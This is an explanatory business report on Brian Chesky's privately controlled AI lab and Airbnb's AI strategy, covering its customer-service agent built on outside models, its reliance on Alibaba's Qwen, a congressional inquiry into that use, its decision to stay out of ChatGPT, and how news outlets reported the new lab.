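# Brian Chesky's new AI lab

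## Who Brian Chesky is and what an AI lab does

Brian Chesky, the chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, also controls a private AI lab that he founded outside Airbnb. Ghaffary, Ludlow and Lung (2026), in *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky plans to start a new AI company*, reported for Bloomberg in June 2026 that he was starting it. In its quarterly report of November 5, Airbnb confirmed that Chesky controls the lab and disclosed that the lab had paid Airbnb $7.1 million. Dina (2026), in *Airbnb can buy into Chesky’s AI lab as revenue grows 19%*, noted that Airbnb did not name the lab or say what it is building, and by early December Chesky had announced no product.

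### Chesky and Airbnb

Chesky studied industrial design at the Rhode Island School of Design. Airbnb dates its founding to 2007, when Chesky and another host took three paying guests into their San Francisco home. According to Garfinkle (2025), seven investors turned down a 10% stake for $150,000 in 2008, a price that valued the company at $1.5 million. Airbnb's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since December 2020. On December 3, 2026, the company was worth about $109 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Insider Selling*, and Chesky was still its chief executive.

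In 2024 Paul Graham, an essayist and start-up investor, coined the term "founder mode" with Chesky's hands-on way of running Airbnb in mind. It means that the head of a large company stays involved in the details, as the founder of a small one has to, instead of leaving them to layers of managers. Chesky has since adopted the term, and in August 2026 he told CNBC that the winners in AI would be the companies that embrace transformation, in "founder mode, not manager mode." Fortune (2026) described him closely watching his employees' AI projects, including their use of tokens, the word fragments AI companies count to bill for their models. A chief executive who works this way has little attention to spare for a second company, which is one reason the new lab matters to Airbnb's shareholders.

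They have limited means of objecting. Airbnb's founders hold shares with 20 votes each, compared with one for an ordinary share, and together control a majority of the votes, according to Airbnb's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator.

### How Airbnb earns money from a booking

Airbnb runs a marketplace where hosts list homes and guests book them. It takes a percentage of each booking as a service fee. Until recently, most hosts and guests shared this fee. In an example Airbnb (2025) gave its hosts, a host who priced a night at $100 received $97 after a 3% fee, while the guest paid about $115, including a fee of 14.1% to 16.5%. Airbnb kept the difference of roughly $18.

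During 2026 Airbnb has been moving hosts to a single fee of 15.5%, which comes entirely out of the host's price. A host who wants to keep receiving $97 must now charge $115, and the guest pays the same total as before. A host who leaves the price at $100 receives $84.50. Hosts who set prices through specialist software switched no later than April 2026. According to Hostaway's *Airbnb's Single Host Fee*, a guide from a seller of such software, the remaining hosts were due to follow by September, or by October in the European Union.

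Airbnb collects its fee when the guest books but counts it as revenue only when the guest checks in. Until then it holds the guest's whole payment, and it generally sends the host's share on the business day after check-in. In 2025 guests booked 533 million nights and seats (a seat is one person's place in an activity such as a cooking class), worth $91.3 billion. Airbnb's revenue for the year was $12.2 billion, about 13 cents per dollar booked, or about $23 per night or seat. Revenue was less than 15.5% of bookings partly because the $91.3 billion includes taxes, on which Airbnb charges no fee, and partly because Airbnb subtracts refunds and promotions from revenue.

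Almost all of that revenue came from stays, so a visitor who looks at forty homes and books none brings in nothing. Airbnb still spends money to attract such visitors, and its brand and performance marketing cost about $1.6 billion in 2025. Its income therefore depends heavily on what happens between a visitor's arrival and the decision to book.

That stretch is longer for homes than for most purchases. A traveler can choose a room in a familiar hotel chain from its brand, location and price. Choosing a stranger's house means studying photos of the bedrooms, the location on the map, earlier guests' reviews and the full cost with cleaning, and often several people have to agree. Chesky made this case to analysts in November 2026, saying that people want to look at photos and compare homes, and that 80% of travelers enjoy researching their trips, as Perez reported in *Airbnb says it’s launching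 an AI travel agent in the first half*. He was promoting Airbnb's own AI product at the time, which gave him a strong reason to stress how poorly a general AI assistant suits travel. But the point about homes doesn't depend on his survey figure.

Where travelers browse also matters. In its own app, Airbnb decides which homes come first, how large the photos are, and whether to offer a car or a private chef too. If a traveler browses inside another company's AI product, that company makes those choices. Airbnb might still earn its fee on the booking, but it would depend on a go-between, as it already does for visitors who reach it through Google. Airbnb listed among its business risks that it may lose traffic to competitors if consumers turn from search engines to AI apps to plan travel.

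### What an AI lab does

An AI lab is a company, or a unit within one, whose main work is researching and training AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input (such as a typed question, a photo or recorded speech) to compute an output. The parameters determine how good the output is. A lab finds them through a process with four main parts, rather than writing them by hand.

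The first is data. A lab gathers large amounts of text, images, audio or video, removes duplicates and junk, and works out what it has the right to use. What it gathers depends on what the model is for. For instance, a lab that wanted a model to operate or create software interfaces would look for recordings of people using software to complete tasks, which are much scarcer than ordinary web pages.

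The lab then trains the model, whose parameters start out as random numbers. A program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the example is usually a passage of text, and the right output is the next token. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. So the lab trains it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where people or software can score the result.

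Researchers use a rule of thumb for the amount of computation in the main stage of training a language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Doubling both the size of the model and the amount of text quadruples the computation. The scale a lab aims for therefore affects its budget more than almost anything else, and a small model for a narrow purpose can cost a tiny fraction as much as a leading general model.

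The lab tests the model throughout, using tasks kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on examples it was trained on and still fail on new ones. It also checks speed and looks for harmful behavior. Many experiments fail at this point, which adds to the lab's costs.

The last step is serving, which means running the finished model on computers to answer users' requests. Training a model is largely a one-time expense, but the cost of serving it grows with every request. Serving a popular model can take more computing power than training it.

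The main costs are computing power and the researchers who know how to use it. The largest companies' spending plans indicate the upper end. *Why Chesky Is Building His AI Lab Outside Airbnb* (Ali, 2026) puts Meta's capital budget for 2026 at $125 billion to $145 billion, Alphabet's at $180 billion to $190 billion and Microsoft's at roughly $190 billion. These sums overstate the cost of AI research because they also cover data centers for the companies' other businesses. Airbnb bought $33 million of property and equipment in 2025, so even the low end of Meta's budget is nearly 3,800 times as much. Airbnb's technology spending goes mostly to people ($2.4 billion on product development that year), and it rents its computers, chiefly from Amazon.

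New labs work on a smaller scale than Meta, but they are still expensive. World Labs and AMI Labs, two young companies that build models of how objects and people move in physical space, have raised billions of dollars within a year (Palazzolo and Hornstein, *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*). That total doesn't show how much they have spent, and investors may be paying for the founders' reputations as much as for chips.

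Chesky has funded the lab himself so far and plans to keep doing so, according to The Information's *Airbnb Reveals New Details of Chesky’s Secretive AI Startup*. He has not published a budget. Even a very large personal fortune could not match Meta's or Microsoft's spending for long, so the lab is more likely to have a narrower aim unless he brings in outside investors. A lab can also save money by starting with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and training it further for its own purpose. This avoids the most expensive stage of development. Chesky has not said whether his lab does this.

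### The model layer and the application layer

People in the AI industry often divide it into a model layer, where companies make AI models, and an application layer, where companies build products on other companies' models. Some companies do both. OpenAI, for example, makes models and also ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot (an AI product that people use mainly by exchanging typed messages).

Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an AI agent can also take actions for a user. For example, if a guest needs to arrive a day late, an agent can change the booking instead of explaining how to do it. The two overlap, since many agents also take instructions through a chat window. Airbnb plans to release its own agent in the first half of 2027, and Perez listed changing reservations and helping with refunds among its tasks. The model behind a chatbot or an agent may come from the company that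 offers the product or from another company.

A travel search illustrates the division between the layers. Suppose a guest types, "a quiet house by a lake for two families in July, with a fenced garden for the dog, under $400 a night." With an old-fashioned search form, the guest would have to translate that request into dates, a number of beds, a price limit and a few checkboxes. In the autumn of 2026, Airbnb released a search feature that accepts requests in ordinary language (Engadget, *Airbnb is threatening to launch an AI travel agent next year*, 2026). There is more than one way to build such a feature.

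In the application layer, a travel company would rent a general model from a company such as OpenAI or Google and pay by the token. Its software sends the model the guest's sentence, with instructions to pick out the place, dates, number of guests, price limit and required features, and to return them in a fixed format. The travel company's ordinary search system then finds and ranks the homes that fit. A few engineers can have a first version running in days, and the company can switch if another model maker offers a better or cheaper model next month.

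A word like "quiet" is harder to handle because it has no checkbox. The company can send the model some guest reviews of each candidate home and have it judge, but then the company pays to process all that text on every search, and the guest has to wait. A general model also lacks the travel company's private record of which homes people opened, compared and booked.

In the model layer, a lab would train a model for the task itself. It might train the model on millions of past searches to predict which home each guest booked, given the guest's request and the photos, reviews, prices and map positions of the homes on the screen. The model's parameters would then reflect patterns that nobody had written down, such as the kinds of street and garden that families choose when they ask for quiet. With suitable data, the lab could also train the model to choose what the guest sees first, such as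 a map for one request and two sets of photos side by side for another.

Such a model might fit the task better and answer faster. It would also need researchers, computing power, regular retraining and lawful access to a great deal of personal data, which a lab outside the travel company would have only if the company supplied it. The largest risk is probably that a general model overtakes it before it has paid for itself, since general models improve every few months at their makers' expense. Many companies compromise by giving an existing model a modest amount of extra training on their own data.

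Chesky placed Airbnb in the application layer. According to Ali, he repeatedly told investors that the company would not train models or stockpile AI chips. He probably meant large models of the kind AI labs make, since Airbnb uses machine learning to detect fraud and match guests to listings. But Bloomberg's sources said his new lab would develop AI models, work he had told investors Airbnb would leave to others.

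## 2023 to May 2026: Airbnb uses other companies' models and stays out of ChatGPT

For more than two years before the first news of his lab, Chesky had Airbnb build its AI products on other companies' models. The products arrived later than he had predicted. His decisions to rely on a Chinese model and to stay out of ChatGPT both drew attention.

### The purchase of GamePlanner.AI

In November 2023 Airbnb bought GamePlanner.AI, a 12-person company that had worked in secret since 2020. It was Airbnb's first acquisition since going public. Airbnb didn't disclose the price, but CNBC put it at just under $200 million, according to Verdict's *Airbnb purchases GamePlanner.AI to accelerate AI projects development* (2023). Airbnb valued the stock portion at about $104.5 million in its filings, according to Skift's *Airbnb’s AI Acquisition Paid Partially in Stock Valued Above $100 Million*. At CNBC's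 figure, Airbnb paid roughly $16 million per employee for a company with no public product, so it was probably paying mostly for the people.

Adam Cheyer, who led the company, had co-founded Siri, which Apple bought and turned into the iPhone's voice assistant. He then co-founded Viv Labs, which Samsung bought to build its own assistant, Bixby. His partner at GamePlanner.AI, Siamak Hodjat, had run Siri's language-processing team at Apple. The Computer History Museum's *Adam Cheyer* describes what the two had built since then only vaguely, as "AI tools to help the world make better decisions."

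Airbnb wanted the team to speed up selected AI projects and build their tools into its platform. Chesky hoped to develop "some of the best interfaces and practical applications for AI" with them. He was therefore interested in how people interact with AI at least two and a half years before the first report of his lab.

Lev-Ram (2023), in *Brian Chesky*, quoted Chesky saying that Airbnb would not develop large language models or lead in AI research, but could lead in "applied AI." His "holy grail" was a travel agent that understood who customers were, instead of only asking where and when they wanted to go. It would suggest trips without a search box, using a detailed profile of each customer and perhaps what Airbnb had learned from customer service.

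On an earnings call in February 2024, Chesky said Airbnb would use existing models from companies such as OpenAI and Google and focus its own work on an interface that adapts to each user. He also told investors to expect "some very big announcements later this year," according to the Voicebot article *Airbnb CEO Hints at Generative AI Plans*.

Cheyer became Airbnb's vice president of AI experience, and Speakers Inc's *Adam Cheyer* (2025), a profile for event organizers, still gave him that title in February 2025. There is little public information about the team after that, so it is hard to tell what Airbnb got for its money.

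The larger plan also fell behind schedule. In May 2023 Chesky promised a whole new Airbnb within a year, with AI at its center, but by late 2024 he was saying it would take years, according to Skift's *The Thrill Is Gone* (2026). He more or less conceded the point in early 2025, in the Masters of Scale podcast interview *Brian Chesky on Airbnb’s emerging reinvention*. He said generative AI hadn't fundamentally changed most of the apps on people's phone home screens, including Airbnb. He compared AI models to highways the industry had built, and said hardly anyone had yet worked out what kind of car to drive on them.

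### Chesky and Sam Altman

Chesky had an unusually close view of OpenAI, the company that started the rush, because he is a friend of its chief executive, Sam Altman. They met through Y Combinator, a program that funds and advises young start-ups. On the podcast, Chesky said he had known Altman for "like 16 years," which suggests they met in about 2009. The Next Web's *Airbnb’s Chesky helped put Sam Altman back in power* dates their meeting to 2006, but Airbnb did not exist then, and Chesky mentioned 2006 only as the year when he thought Altman was a founder in the program.

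By Chesky's account, he and Altman reconnected in the summer of 2022, after OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E. Chesky offered advice on how to win over artists, who feared the tool would replace them. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Chesky told Altman to expect the growing pains Airbnb had over ten years to come in about one. They began meeting every couple of weeks. Chesky advised on hiring, branding, product and design, and left research and technology to OpenAI.

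In November 2023, the same week that Airbnb announced the GamePlanner.AI purchase, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Chesky learned of it from a WhatsApp group and texted Altman, who replied that he didn't really know why. Over the next few days Chesky helped him with public relations. He told Altman to state plainly what he knew and didn't know, to blame nobody, and to look after the employees. The board then named Emmett Shear, one of Chesky's early mentors, as interim chief executive. Chesky, Shear and others worked in the background to get the board and Altman talking, and Altman got his job back.

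Chesky played down his part in Altman's return, saying that people "way beyond me" had found the solution and that he had no official role at OpenAI. The Next Web credited him with helping to broker the return and said he was reportedly a candidate for OpenAI's board. Chesky's account is first-hand, but he is Altman's friend. He concluded that a board should not blindside its chief executive and that a chief executive should be open with the board.

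Chesky reportedly also introduced Altman to Jony Ive, the former Apple designer best known for the iPhone. On the podcast, the host recalled an earlier conversation in which Chesky had talked about exploring an AI interface with Ive, but Chesky did not mention the introduction.

Altman could therefore count Chesky as a friend and an unpaid adviser. He could not count Airbnb as a particularly large customer.

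### A customer-service agent built on 13 models

Airbnb's main AI product of 2025 was a customer-service assistant. Other travel companies had begun with tools for choosing a destination, but Chesky said in Airbnb's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that he had started with customer service because it was the hardest problem. A guest locked out at midnight needs a correct answer quickly. The assistant has to follow nearly 100 company policies, and the guest and the host may write in different languages. It also has to detect when someone's safety is at stake and pass the case to a person.

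Airbnb made the assistant available to all its English-speaking US users in May 2025. In October it added buttons that let users change or cancel a reservation immediately, which made the assistant a limited kind of agent.

Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Airbnb embraces a paradox* that Airbnb's AI customer service agent ran on 13 specialized models. Lung (2025) reported in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* that the models came from OpenAI, Google, the Chinese company Alibaba and makers of open-source models. A company can mix models because answering one message takes several steps. One model might work out which booking the guest means, another might find the policy that applies, and a third might write the reply. Each step adds delay and cost, and many don't need the strongest model available.

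That helps explain why Chesky told Lung that Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. He said it was very good and also "fast and cheap." Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, he said, but not much in the live service, because others were faster and cost less. This was an ordinary engineering decision for a customer-service chat with millions of users, but it was awkward for OpenAI because Chesky was advising its chief executive.

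Airbnb's own figures showed good early results. In October 2025 it said that 15% fewer users needed a human representative, and that the average time to resolve an issue had fallen from nearly three hours to six seconds. The six-second figure presumably covers only cases the assistant settled without a human, since a person could not handle a complaint that quickly. By February 2026 the assistant was resolving about a third of issues without a human, and by May more than 40%. Chesky also told analysts that cost per booking, apparently for customer support, was about 10% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. None of these figures measures how many customers got what they wanted or how many gave up.

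### Congress asks about Qwen

Chesky's praise of Qwen prompted a letter from Congress six months later. On April 29, 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, wrote to him (2026). Their committees were jointly investigating how American companies use Chinese AI models.

The chairmen accused Chinese AI labs of large-scale theft through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In their account, the labs copied the abilities of American models this way and then gave the results away as open-weight models, which companies such as Airbnb built into their products. They also described three risks to a company that uses a Chinese model:

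- **Censorship.** Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values," so a model may distort or leave out information.
- **Weak safeguards.** In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common tricks for getting around its safeguards, against 8% for comparable American models.
- **Exposure of data.** A company that reaches a model over the internet may send customers' information to servers within reach of Chinese law, which obliges firms to assist state intelligence work.

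The second point is the weakest in Airbnb's case. The government tests and the two other studies the chairmen cited, from Cisco and CrowdStrike, examined models from DeepSeek, a different Chinese company. The chairmen extended the findings to Qwen, arguing that Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese content rules. But a model's resistance to malicious requests depends largely on how its developer trained it and what filters the user adds. Political censorship also poses little risk in a conversation about a refund.

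The data risk depends on where Airbnb runs Qwen, which the chairmen did not know. Because Qwen is open-weight, Airbnb could run it on computers it controls without sending any data to Alibaba. It could also pay Alibaba or another company to run the model. The chairmen drew this distinction themselves, and their first request was for a list of every Chinese model Airbnb used or was testing, with each model's purpose and where it ran.

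They made seven more requests. They asked for any security checks Airbnb had carried out, including audits for hidden flaws in the models' parameters, which are a concern wherever a model runs. They also asked how customer data reached each outside provider and how much data each model had processed each month. They wanted Airbnb's correspondence with Chinese AI companies, anything it had written about whether the models were products of distillation, and internal comparisons with non-Chinese models, including presentations to the board. The documents were due by May 13 and an in-person briefing by May 20.

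The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and it is unclear whether Airbnb met either deadline. Qwen was still cheap to run, but using it had now drawn a congressional investigation, which gave Airbnb a reason to want an American model that was about as fast and cheap.

### Why Airbnb stayed out of ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI began letting other companies put small apps inside ChatGPT. Airbnb declined to add one. Booking.com and Expedia were the first travel brands to join, according to ShortTermRentalz's *ChatGPT launches travel apps with Expedia and Booking.com*.

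Suppose a traveler asks ChatGPT for a hotel in Lisbon and mentions Booking.com, or ChatGPT suggests the company's app. ChatGPT sends the request to Booking.com through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Booking.com returns current prices, photos and available rooms, which appear in the chat. The traveler can look at a map and refine the request in ordinary words. But the traveler has to book on Booking.com's own site, according to AltexSoft's *ChatGPT Turns into a Travel Hub with Expedia and Booking.com Integrations*.

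Chesky told Lung that OpenAI's tools weren't "quite ready." He said Airbnb's app would have to run inside ChatGPT in an "almost self-contained" way because Airbnb is a community of verified members. He also said on CNBC that OpenAI's software kit for developers "wasn't quite robust enough," according to Geekflare's *Airbnb delays ChatGPT integration as Chesky says tech isn’t ready*. He knew the product well because he had advised OpenAI on it. OpenAI pointed out that it had released the technology as a preview for developers and that more features were coming.

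The Information reported that Chesky attributed the decision to a technical issue, the steps people must take to verify their identities, and not to competition. Asked whether Airbnb would join eventually, he said, "I think so."

The technical reason is convincing for keeping bookings out of ChatGPT, but less so for search. About 90% of Airbnb's guests message the host, and nobody can send a message without a verified ID. Booking a hotel room doesn't require messaging anyone. Airbnb could still have let travelers look at homes in the chat, as Booking.com did with its listings, and checked their IDs when they came to its own site to book.

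Competition probably mattered too, whatever Chesky said that week. In August 2025 he had told analysts that he didn't expect travelers to have an outside agent simply book their Airbnb, "because we're not a commodity," although he thought such agents might send Airbnb customers. In February 2026 he went further in Airbnb's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), describing Airbnb's own AI as its strongest defense against disintermediation, in which a go-between separates a company from its customers. A chatbot could list homes, he said, but it didn't have Airbnb's 200 million verified identities or 500 million reviews. Those assets are worth more to Airbnb if travelers have to use its own app to get them.

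Skift's *Chesky Disses Rivals’ Chatbots* suggested that Chesky would do better to admit that Airbnb was behind. That was a fair criticism of Airbnb's own search, which in February 2026 was using AI for only a very small share of visitors. It is harder to argue that Airbnb lost much by staying out of ChatGPT.

The apps in ChatGPT got off to a slow start. In December 2025 OpenAI opened the program to any approved travel brand, so Booking.com and Expedia became just two of the apps in a directory, according to Hospitality Today's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT to third-party travel apps*. In March 2026 OpenAI backed away from handling purchases itself and moved its checkout feature into partners' apps. Shares in Expedia and the owner of Booking.com jumped on the news, according to Hotel Report's *OpenAI’s stunning admission*. This was presumably because OpenAI now looked less like a future rival.

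By the end of that month ChatGPT had more than 300 apps, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that users had trouble finding them and that the companies behind them had held back features. Hospitality Today's *ChatGBT app store struggles to gain traction* added that most apps still sent people elsewhere to pay, and that developers received very little data on how people used them. Many partners shared Airbnb's reluctance to let OpenAI control payments and customer relationships, but they had joined anyway and limited their apps.

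In May 2026 Chesky cited this history to support his decision, but he overstated it. He told analysts that OpenAI had shut down its third-party apps in March, but hundreds were available at the end of that month. He may have been thinking of the retreat from checkout.

He also said that visitors who came to Airbnb from ChatGPT were more likely to book than those who came from Google. If so, Airbnb was getting some benefit from ChatGPT without building anything for it. He gave no figures, though, and a higher booking rate may mean little if few visitors come from ChatGPT. Ghaffary and colleagues noted that Airbnb still had no app in ChatGPT in June 2026.

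### A technology chief from Meta

On January 14, 2026, Airbnb hired Ahmad Al-Dahle from Meta as its chief technology officer, in charge of engineering and data science. He replaced Ari Balogh, who had stepped aside in December after seven years at the company, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026).

Al-Dahle had spent 16 years at Apple, where in 2014 he created the group that developed the AI for its self-driving car project. He moved to Meta in 2020 to lead mapping and applied AI in Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets. In early 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, he founded Meta's generative AI group. It produced Llama, a family of openly released models that had more than a billion downloads, according to AltexSoft's *Airbnb’s New CTO Is Former Meta AI Chief and Apple Engineer*. His teams also added AI features to Facebook,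 Instagram and WhatsApp.

PhocusWire's *Airbnb names Ahmad Al-Dahle CTO* quotes an email to employees in which Chesky called Al-Dahle "one of the world's leading experts in AI" and wrote of a chance to shape how people interact with AI. Altman was publicly delighted. He wrote that companies far removed from AI, like those in travel, were "quite interesting," according to Finviz's *Airbnb Names Meta's Llama Architect Ahmad Al-Dahle As CTO*. Skift called the appointment "a serious hire" and said it needed to be, because Chesky had long been promising an AI transformation.

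Airbnb hired Al-Dahle, who had led the work on Llama, though it had no intention of making its own large models. Chesky explained on the February call that Airbnb could take the same model a rival used and train it further on Airbnb's millions of customer interactions. Someone who has built a large model from scratch is well qualified to direct that work. Al-Dahle had also led product teams at Meta, which was equally useful experience for Airbnb. He would have been just as natural a choice for a new AI lab, and Airbnb disclosed in November 2026 that he has a stake in Chesky's.

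### What Chesky told investors about models

Ali summarized Chesky's message to Wall Street as a promise that Airbnb would neither train models nor stockpile AI chips, which is a fair paraphrase of what Chesky said on the February call. When a Morgan Stanley analyst asked how AI spending would affect Airbnb's margins, Chesky answered that "unlike other companies, we're not building models," and that Airbnb did not have "a huge CapEx cost base," meaning heavy spending on equipment and buildings. He didn't think investors would see the AI spending in Airbnb's profit-and-loss account. Earlier on the call, he had said that Airbnb was not building data centers and could grow without investing "billions or tens of billions of dollars." Chips account for much of the cost of an AI data center, so that statement covers most of what Ali said about chips.

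His statement did not rule out training existing models further. On the same call, Chesky described the customer-service agent as "trained on millions of our support interactions." Business Chief's *Why is Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky All-In On AI?* quoted him as saying that Airbnb would fine-tune the best existing foundation models (large, general models that others adapt) on its own data and was not trying to build one itself.

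He also gave investors a reason to expect this would be enough. The models behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude "are not proprietary," he said, meaning that any company can pay to use them. Airbnb could therefore build whatever its competitors built. But competitors couldn't pay to use Airbnb's data, hosts or customer service, so he expected specialized travel products to beat general ones.

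Airbnb softened its promise about costs within three months. On the May call, Ellie Mertz, its chief financial officer, said that the company was using more AI internally and that this expense would grow during the year. By then, AI was writing nearly 60% of the code Airbnb's engineers produced. Mertz expected savings elsewhere to offset the cost, and Airbnb slightly raised its profit margin forecast. The expense she described was for using AI, which is far cheaper than training a large model, so it didn't contradict Chesky's statement about not building models.

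Chesky spent longer on the problems with chatbots. He said users need to see photos and compare homes, a point he would repeat in November. He also complained that chatbots make users type requests when dragging a price slider would be easier, and that they are designed for one person when most Airbnb bookings involve a group. He said nobody had yet worked out AI for travel or online shopping, and described Airbnb's own AI search as still in "research development mode."

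That was on May 7, four weeks before the news of his lab. His statements about not building models were about Airbnb, so a lab he controls himself doesn't contradict them, but it doesn't fit well with his reasoning. If any company can rent an excellent general model, a new lab needs to make something that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't already sell. The faults he had just listed suggest what he thought that could be, although a good designer could fix several of them, such as the missing slider, without training a model.

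## June 2026: the report of a new lab and how it was read

On Thursday, June 4, 2026, four weeks after that earnings call, Ghaffary and colleagues reported that Chesky was starting an AI lab. Their sources spoke anonymously because the plan was not public, and representatives of Chesky and Airbnb declined to comment. That evening, Schaal (2026) also reported the plan in *Airbnb’s Brian Chesky Is Creating an AI Lab*, on the travel-news site Skift, citing a person close to Airbnb. One person also confirmed the plan to the technology site TechCrunch, according to People Matters' *Airbnb CEO eyes new AI lab*.

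| Claim | Ghaffary and colleagues | Schaal | TechCrunch, as relayed by People Matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesky is starting an AI lab | Several people | One person | One person |
| It will develop AI models | Several people | No source of his own | No source of its own |
| It may focus on user interaction and design | Several people | No source of his own | No source of its own |
| Funding is at an early stage | One person | One person | Not mentioned |
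| Chesky will stay chief executive of Airbnb | Several people | Not mentioned | One person |
| Chesky will not be the lab's chief executive | One person | One person | One person |

All three outlets reported that Chesky would not run the lab day to day, but each relied on one person for this, possibly the same person. Only Bloomberg's sources described what the lab would do. They said Chesky was still considering the focus on user interaction and design, and one warned that the details could change.

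The Next Web noted that it was unclear whether the lab planned to train its own models or build on existing ones.

Ghaffary and colleagues also wrote that Chesky was in the early stages of "funding" the lab, which could mean spending his own money or raising other people's. Sunil (2026), in *Airbnb to open AI lab as CEO Chesky expands company’s AI push*, changed the word to "fundraising." Two weeks later, Ali mentioned personal funds and outside investors. By November, The Information reported that Chesky had so far paid for everything himself.

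### Mistakes in the coverage

Some outlets got the lab's owner or its purpose wrong. Sunil's headline reported that Airbnb was opening the lab, but the article correctly described it as Chesky's venture. The difference matters to Airbnb's shareholders, who would bear the lab's costs and own a share of whatever it made if Airbnb owned it. Because Chesky controls the lab privately, Airbnb gets only what it negotiates.

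*Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky plans to launch a new AI lab* (Rajan, 2026), a summary for the news app Inshorts, called the lab a "unit" that would create interactive travel-planning tools and credited this to Bloomberg. But Ghaffary and colleagues did not report that the lab would work on travel. They mentioned travel and online shopping as background when describing Chesky's view that AI in those fields needs more than a text chatbot. Rajan was condensing a NewsBytes article, so the mistake may have started there.

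Entrepreneur's *Airbnb’s Brian Chesky Passed on OpenAI* treated the lab's focus on user interaction and design as settled. It also stated that Airbnb had never partnered with OpenAI. Airbnb had not partnered with OpenAI on an app inside ChatGPT, but it was already using OpenAI's models.

### Why the lab is outside Airbnb

Ali thought the reason was Wall Street, and that Chesky had learned from Meta's costly investment in the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds. Meta reported its losses on the project every quarter, so investors could see them and object. Ali concluded that a chief executive who wants to make a bet investors will punish should make it out of their sight.

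The accounting supports him, because if Airbnb ran the lab, the researchers' pay and the rented computers would be expenses that reduced its profit. A hypothetical cost of $500 million a year would have equaled about 4% of Airbnb's 2025 revenue and raised its product development spending by a fifth. With the lab under Chesky instead, none of its costs appear in Airbnb's accounts unless the lab and Airbnb do business with each other. Chesky had told investors in February not to expect AI spending to show up in Airbnb's profit-and-loss account, so he had a reason to keep the lab's costs out of it.

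But the $500 million is only an illustration, and Ali's explanation depends on the lab being expensive. He called it a frontier lab, which usually means one that competes to make the most capable models, but Bloomberg's sources had not described it that way. A small lab with a narrow purpose might cost $50 million a year, less than half a percent of Airbnb's revenue, and Airbnb could have paid for it without most investors noticing.

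Investors were also fairly relaxed about AI spending. Chesky told CNBC in August that Airbnb would spend "a lot more" on AI tokens in 2026 than it had forecast, according to The City Weekly's *Chesky says Airbnb will spend ‘a lot more’ on AI*. Airbnb's shares rose 15% that Friday, after strong results and a higher forecast for the year. This is only partial evidence against Ali's view, since Airbnb's spending came with faster growth, and a new lab with no product would have had none. Chesky also couldn't have known in June how investors would react in August.

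A simpler possible reason, which doesn't depend on the lab's size, is that Chesky wanted to own it. He held about 66.8 million Airbnb shares at the end of 2025, according to AktienCheck's *Airbnb Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site. That is roughly an eighth of the company. If a lab inside Airbnb became worth $10 billion, his share would be a little over $1 billion. If he owned the lab outright, he would have the full $10 billion, but he would also bear the full loss if it failed.

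Money may not be the main attraction of owning the lab, since Chesky has signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Ownership also lets him set the lab's goals without persuading Airbnb's board, and the lab can sell to companies, such as Booking.com, that would hesitate to buy from an Airbnb subsidiary. Bloomberg's sources gave no motive, so this explanation, like Ali's, is an inference.

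### Why Chesky wanted a lab at all

Keeping costs away from Airbnb would explain why Chesky put the lab outside the company, but not why he wanted one. The Next Web attributed that to a loss of trust, arguing that Silicon Valley's biggest founders no longer expect the leading labs to build what they need, and that Chesky had decided buying AI from them was not enough.

Part of this argument rests on a misreading of what Chesky told Lung in October 2025. He complained only about the tools for connecting Airbnb's app to ChatGPT, which OpenAI could improve without changing its models. The Next Web wrote more broadly that Airbnb had not made a deal with an AI company because existing products weren't ready for what he wanted to build.

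Airbnb has also kept working on a better interface itself. In November, Perez quoted Chesky describing an agent that assembles maps, photos and calendars to suit each request. If that agent runs on other companies' models, as Airbnb's earlier AI products did, those models are good enough for at least part of what he wants.

The Next Web's other two examples, Hark and Thinking Machines Lab, are start-ups working on new ways to interact with AI. Their founders came from robotics and from OpenAI, so the founders look more like competitors who saw an opportunity than customers who got tired of waiting. Both examples still support The Next Web's more modest point that several well-funded people think the leading labs have prioritized intelligence over the interface.

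OpenAI, though, has been working on AI hardware with Jony Ive. The City Weekly credited Chesky with helping to start that collaboration, so he had good reason to know that OpenAI was looking beyond the chatbot. He may still have thought it was moving too slowly, or wanted to try a different idea himself.

Schaal asked whether the lab was an admission that Airbnb's own AI work "hasn't been up to par," or whether AI had become too big for Chesky not to take a larger stake in it. The evidence available in June could not settle either question.

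Chesky later gave the first idea some support. He told CNBC in August that Airbnb had been "maybe middle of the pack in AI" before Al-Dahle became its technology chief in January. But that hire is also the best reason to doubt Schaal's suggestion. By June, someone with the right experience had already been in charge of catching up for five months. Chesky said in the same interview that Airbnb had cut the time it takes to develop a product by about 60% and was releasing about 80% more features than a year before. He said AI was probably the main explanation for Airbnb's results. He was speaking after an excellent quarter and had good reason to be generous with credit, but he doesn't sound like a chief executive who has given up on his own engineers.

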